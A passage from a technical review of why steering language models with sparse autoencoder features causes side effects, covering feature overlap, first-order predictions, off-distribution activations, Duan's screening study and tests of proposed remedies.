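In a hypothetical example, two features have decoder directions of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.3. The second feature's encoder measures the residual stream along that feature's own decoder direction, and the feature activates when this value reaches 10. If the value starts at 0, adding $\alpha$ units of the first direction raises it by $0.3\alpha$. Adding 20 units raises it to 6, so the second feature stays off, but adding 40 raises it to 12 and the feature activates. Someone who tested only 20 units would conclude that the first feature had no effect on the second. Side effects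 could therefore appear suddenly beyond a feature's effective range. On a token where the value started at 7, 10 units would be enough to activate the second feature, so the change would look more gradual over a long text, where starting values vary between tokens.

An overlap of 0.3 is realistic for close neighbors. Khan and colleagues measured 100 refusal-related features in one of these SAEs. On average, a feature had a cosine similarity of 0.39 with the most similar other direction and 0.19 with the 50 most similar. They also found that features in crowded neighborhoods needed smaller steering factors to raise refusals. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, the rank correlation between crowding and the required factor was −0.55. They suggest that steering with a crowded feature also recruits its neighbors. The neighbors of easily steered features were 3.4 times as closely aligned with a general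 refusal direction as the neighbors of features that were hard to steer. This supports their explanation less than it seems to, because they computed the refusal direction by averaging the selected features, so a feature in a dense cluster of them would tend to have well-aligned neighbors anyway. On Qwen3-8B, crowding didn't predict the required factor among the features that responded.

If neighboring features help with the intended effect, they may also cause side effects, but Khan and colleagues left that question for later work. Liu, Wang and Zou improved steering by deliberately adding features with similar directions. Whether such features also cause side effects depends on what they represent. In an image model, *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) finds an average cosine similarity of 0.23 between steering directions for 100 kinds of object, but 0.91 for beetles and cockroaches and 0.84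 for dolphins and sharks. Steering that model towards beetles would push it almost as hard towards cockroaches, a side effect that a user could guess.

### The first-order approximation

A more general version of the overlap account comes from Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*. Let $\phi_j(\mathbf{x})$ be the activation of feature $j$ at a later layer when the residual stream at the steered layer is $\mathbf{x}$. If steering adds a small amount $\alpha$ of the decoder direction $\mathbf{d}_i$, then

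$$\phi_j(\mathbf{x} + \alpha\mathbf{d}_i) - \phi_j(\mathbf{x}) \approx \alpha\,\nabla\phi_j(\mathbf{x})\cdot\mathbf{d}_i$$

The gradient $\nabla\phi_j(\mathbf{x})$ is the direction in which a small change to $\mathbf{x}$ raises feature $j$ fastest. Steering a feature has wide side effects if its decoder direction partly lines up with many of these gradients. Because the gradient depends on $\mathbf{x}$, the same steering vector can have different effects in different texts. Under the formula, steering one feature can also change a second even if steering the second doesn't change the first, whereas the cosine similarity of their decoder directions is symmetric.

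The approximation should fail wherever the response isn't linear, as in the example above. While the second feature is off, a tiny push doesn't change its activation, so its gradient is zero. The formula therefore predicts no effect at any strength, even though the feature fires at 40 units.

The formula also predicts that the effects of several features add up. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found an exception in Qwen3-1.7B, using features for philosophy of mind, AI self-disclaimers and wonder. The model could still write a recipe for tomato soup after they subtracted 500 units of any one of these, but when they subtracted all three at once, some recipes kept their layout with meaningless codes in place of the content. The combined steering vector is longer than any single one, so they also tried five other sets of three features with the same combined length. Those sets damaged the text in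 other ways, but none of their 360 outputs contained the codes.

Even a small push may have unintended effects. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) uses steering vectors to study the second-order term that the formula leaves out. Along a few "sharp" directions, tiny changes to the vector cause large and erratic changes in behavior. Steering along these directions moved behavior the wrong way 53% to 100% of the time, depending on the setting. Removing a steering vector's component along them barely changed the vector (cosine similarity with the original was above 0.974) but typically cut the curvature to a quarter of its original value.

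### Detecting a concept and writing it

Some apparent side effects are labeling errors. Examples include the month feature that makes Gemma write years and many of the features that Arad and colleagues would call input features. Such effects should appear at any steering strength that has an effect, and a description of what the feature promotes would predict them. Overlap would cause side effects even if every label were correct.

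Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, show problems with applying an SAE's encoder to a steering vector. They computed a steering vector for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) in Gemma 2 2B from pairs of prompts that differ only in the answer chosen. They then passed it through the encoder of an SAE with 16,384 features to see which concepts the vector contained.

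The result reflected the SAE more than the steering vector. Features 4888 and 15603 had activations of 95.0 and 36.3. When Mayne and colleagues gave the SAE a vector of zeros, which contains no concepts, the same two features ranked highest, at 89.1 and 35.9. The encoder adds a fixed bias when computing each feature's activation, and a steering vector is so much shorter than a normal model activation that the biases outweigh it. Lengthening the vector doesn't help. Normal model activations point strongly against feature 4888 whatever the text, and the encoder's bias of 86.2 for that feature offsets this. The steering vector is the difference between two average activations, so it lacks this constant component and the bias has nothing to offset.

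The second problem is that SAE activations can't be negative. Of the features active on either set of prompts, 51.2% were more active on the prompts without corrigibility. The steering vector subtracts these features, and the SAE tends to give them an activation of zero. It can also activate a different feature instead. Feature 14004 was active on the prompts without corrigibility, and its direction has a cosine similarity of −0.82 with that of feature 3517. Subtracting feature 14004 is therefore largely the same as adding feature 3517, and the SAE activated feature 3517, which was rarely active on either set of prompts. For each of seven behaviors, between 44 and 58 of the 100 features that differed most between the two sets were more active on the prompts without the behavior.

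A feature's decoder direction is one component of an activation, whereas a steering vector is the difference between two sets of activations, which increases many components and decreases about as many. Turning up a single feature leaves out the decreases. This may be one reason steering vectors beat single features on some topics, and why rebuilding a steering vector from SAE features weakened it in Conmy and Nanda's work. Mayne and colleagues suggest running the SAE on each set of activations separately and then subtracting the results, which would keep the negative amounts.

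They also point out that steering along the same direction may lower one feature in one text and raise an opposite one in another, depending on which was active. If so, no single list of a direction's effects can be correct for every text.

### Concepts that go together

Correlated concepts may explain why steering with Anthropic's anti-abortion feature also shifted answers about immigration, as Anthropic's prompts about abortion did. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) tested side effects more broadly in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*. They steered two Gemma 3 models and Qwen2.5-7B towards about 50 behaviors each, using difference-in-means vectors rather than SAE features, and had a judge model score every answer from 1 to 4 on 67 behaviors.

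Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a significant side effect, typically a change of 0.20 to 0.25 points. About 64% of the variation followed one pattern, with answers becoming either more elaborate or more terse. In unsteered answers, the strongest pattern explained only 8.6% to 10.0% of the variation, so the side effects of steering don't simply reflect which behaviors usually occur together. Part of this difference may come from noise, since scores for single answers vary more than averages over many answers.

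The same data are evidence against explaining side effects by simple overlap between steering directions. The best of several similarity measures explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. In 18% to 26% of the pairs where each behaviour affected the other, one effect was an increase and the other a decrease. For example, steering Gemma-3-4B towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The first-order formula can account for this difference, but a symmetric similarity measure can't.

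Direct measures of which features fire together have so far predicted side effects poorly. Khan and colleagues found that these measures added little to what crowding already predicted, but 59 of the 75 features in one of their tests never fired on the prompts they used to measure firing together. A proper test would check whether the features that change under steering are the ones that usually fire with the steered feature.

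### States outside normal use

Templeton and colleagues usually had to push features beyond their range in ordinary text. Steering vectors can also need to be much larger than natural changes in activation. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) studied one task in a Qwen model and one in a Llama model. Their steering vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical change in activation when the model switched answers naturally. Steering vectors of the natural length had almost no effect.

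*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that adding a random steering vector almost surely produces an activation that no real prompt could produce. Only finitely many prompts fit in a model's context window, so their activations are scattered points in a continuous space, and almost any shift, however small, would miss them. The theorem therefore can't explain why damage grows with steering strength. *Why Steering Works* (2026) assumes that a model's ability declines as its activations move away from the region that normal ones occupy, which describes the pattern but doesn't test its cause.

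*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) provides better evidence. It uses questions such as what day comes four days after Monday to compare pushing activations in a straight line with moving them along a curve fitted to normal activations. Moving them along the curve produced outputs closer to the model's natural ones. But this requires knowing the shape of the curve, which is much easier for days of the week than for honesty.

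The side effects seem to come partly from the size of the push, which does some damage in any direction, and partly from the feature directions themselves. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen compared suppressing three features with pushing in 50 random directions that disturbed the residual stream by the same amount. The meaningless codes appeared in 7 of 72 outputs with the features and in 6 of 2,400 with the random directions. In Gemma-2-2B, turning up three features broke 58.3% of answers to unrelated requests, compared with 1.7% for random pushes of the same length. The random directions in Qwen still reduced the variety of the vocabulary by a third.

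Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, offer another explanation for sudden effects. They moved activations around circles in the model's internal space and measured how far later layers spread neighboring points apart. The layers squeezed points together around normal activations, but spread them apart at a barrier between two normal activations. They infer that a model corrects small disturbances within regions called basins, and that steering works by carrying an activation over a barrier into another basin. In Llama 3 8B, moving one token's activation into the refusal basin was enough to make the model refuse a harmless request.

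On this account, a side effect could appear abruptly even if two features don't overlap, because crossing a barrier changes everything that differs between the basins. But Ong and colleagues found only slight departures from a straight line as they increased the steering factor within the range where text stayed intact. This suggests that the average side effect grows steadily and can be substantial well before the text breaks down. It doesn't rule out thresholds or barriers, because averages over 96 prompts could hide jumps that occur at different strengths on different prompts.

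### Predicting side effects before steering

Duan tested whether measurements that take little compute can predict which features will cause side effects when steered. The study used 300 features in each of four models: GPT-2 Small, Pythia-70M (a very small research model), Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each feature, Duan took 48-token Wikipedia passages, some that activate the feature strongly and some that activate it barely or not at all, and added one unit of the feature's decoder direction at the last token.

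Stability measures whether a feature has the same effect in different texts. If $\Delta\boldsymbol{\ell}_k$ is the change in the scores of all possible next tokens in text $k$, and $\overline{\Delta\boldsymbol{\ell}}$ is the average over $n$ texts, then

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left|\cos\left(\Delta\boldsymbol{\ell}_k,\, \overline{\Delta\boldsymbol{\ell}}\right)\right|$$

A signed version leaves out the absolute value, so that opposite effects count against a feature. Collateral spread is the average number of features at a later layer whose activation changes by more than 0.05. Duan's main version divides this by the average size of the effect on the output:

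$$C = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_k \left|\{\,j : |\Delta u_{kj}| > 0.05\,\}\right|}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_k \|\Delta\boldsymbol{\ell}_k\|}$$

Here $\Delta u_{kj}$ is the change in later feature $j$, which comes from a fixed panel of frequently active features. The division keeps a strong feature from appearing to have more side effects just because its overall effect is larger. But $C$ counts every change, including expected ones, so if turning up a wedding feature raised a marriage feature, that would count as collateral.

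The predictors include how crowded a feature's direction is, the lengths of its encoder and decoder vectors, which other features fire with it, and its output footprint, which is how much the decoder direction would change the output scores if it acted on them directly. Duan fitted a regression on some features and tested it on the rest. When the regression left out how strongly features normally activate, its predictions had rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.59 with signed stability and 0.38 to 0.63 with the number of later features that moved. These predictions are useful and much better than those based on a feature's frequency alone, but they leave most of the variation unexplained.

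Duan then used the regression to rank features it hadn't been fitted on, and steered the model on new texts with the features ranked cleanest and messiest. An asterisk marks a difference significant at the 5% level.

| Model | Best single predictor | Stability, clean vs messy | Collateral per effect, clean vs messy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | Crowding (0.47 with features moved) | 0.610 vs 0.538* | 3.49 vs 4.01* |
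| Pythia-70M | Output footprint (0.39 with features moved) | 0.879 vs 0.803* | 0.682 vs 0.707 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Encoder length (0.35 with signed stability) | 0.174 vs 0.214 | 0.433 vs 0.450* |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Output footprint (0.46 with features moved) | 0.220 vs 0.212 | 0.209 vs 0.281* |

Crowding was the best predictor of both stability and collateral only in GPT-2, which suggests that overlapping directions are not the main cause of side effects in every model. In Pythia, crowding was the best predictor of stability, but all the measures of direction and length together had a correlation of only 0.09 with the number of features moved. Duan concludes that the screening method carries over between models but no single mechanism does. The four SAEs also differ in design, so the differences in results may come from the SAEs rather than the models.

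The Llama predictor is partly an artifact of decoder vector length. Decoder vectors in that SAE vary in length, so steering by one "unit" changes the model's activations more for some features than for others, and a longer vector also has a larger output footprint. Duan's screening result for Llama avoids this problem, because the two groups affected the output almost equally and the clean group still had 26% less collateral per unit of effect.

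For someone choosing features, comparing the clean group with random features is more informative than comparing it with the messiest ones. In Gemma, collateral was 0.433 for the clean group and 0.434 for random features, so screening helped only to avoid the worst features. In GPT-2, the clean features were more stable than random ones, but their collateral wasn't significantly lower (3.49 against 3.83).

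The steering in this study is also far weaker than the steering used to change behavior. One unit at one token barely alters the next-word probabilities, whereas Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen subtracted 200 units at every token to change the voice of Gemma-2-2B. The first-order approximation should work best for small pushes, but the side effects that matter to users come from large ones. In GPT-2, Duan also tried 0.5 and 2 units. The clean features were still more stable at both strengths, but at 2 units they no longer had significantly less collateral.

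Ong and colleagues predicted side effects at steering strengths high enough to change behavior. Using unsteered text, they learned a map from changes at one layer to changes at a later one, and trained probes to recognize each behavior at the later layer. For side effects they flagged as major, they correctly predicted whether the behavior would increase or decrease 68% to 78% of the time. The size of an effect depended mostly on which behavior was affected. Their method needs only a direction and a probe, so researchers could try it on SAE features.

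### Tests of the proposed remedies

Duan found no sign that larger SAEs reduce side effects, although Anthropic had hoped their features would be more specific. When Duan repeated the Llama test with a dictionary four times as large, collateral per unit of effect was slightly higher in five of the six groups of features. The comparison is loose because the SAE that measured the collateral also grew. Khan and colleagues found that larger dictionaries are also more crowded, with the average similarity between a feature and its nearest neighbor rising from 0.39 to 0.55 as the dictionary grew from about 16,000 features to 65,000. This may be harmless if the new neighbors are finer versions of the same concept, but it means that turning up one feature still moves others.

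Multiplicative steering, which scales a feature only where it is already active, did badly in the one refusal test by O'Brien and colleagues. It also can't introduce a concept that is absent from the text. Wu and colleagues tried a milder change on AxBench, clamping a feature only where its activation was below the target so that steering never lowered it, but this made no significant difference. Conditional steering has worked better, though much of the improvement comes from the detector that determines when to steer.

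Steering only the response can make steering less effective. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) uses steering vectors to counteract system prompts that make a model dishonest or dismissive. Compared with steering every token, steering only the response lowered Qwen3.6-27B's best honesty score from about 80 to 50 and its best compassion score from about 80 to 65. Llama-3.3-70B showed the same pattern. Anthropic worried that steering the question would change how the model interprets it, but here that change seems to have produced much of the improvement.

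Steering for a shorter time looks more promising. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) steers OLMo 3 7B towards refusing harmful requests, starting at the last token of the prompt. Steering briefly kept most of the effect of steering throughout and lowered the model's MMLU-Pro score less. In one example, steering only that last token made the model begin with "Sorry", and it went on to refuse without further steering. This work also used a steering vector, but Ding and colleagues rely on the same idea when they turn up refusal features for only the first few tokens.

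Anthropic's last suggestion was to study circuits, meaning groups of components that work together. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's three features are evidence that components do work together, since their joint effect wasn't visible in any of them alone. Shih and colleagues found that replacing the activation at one layer with the one the model naturally has when it gives the target answer produced less than 2% of the effect of doing so at all the remaining layers. An edit to one feature at one layer may therefore need to be very large because it replaces many smaller changes elsewhere. A-PSR partly tests this idea by steering at every layer. Its answers still lost more relevance than prompted ones, so spreading the change across layers doesn't by itself remove the side effects.
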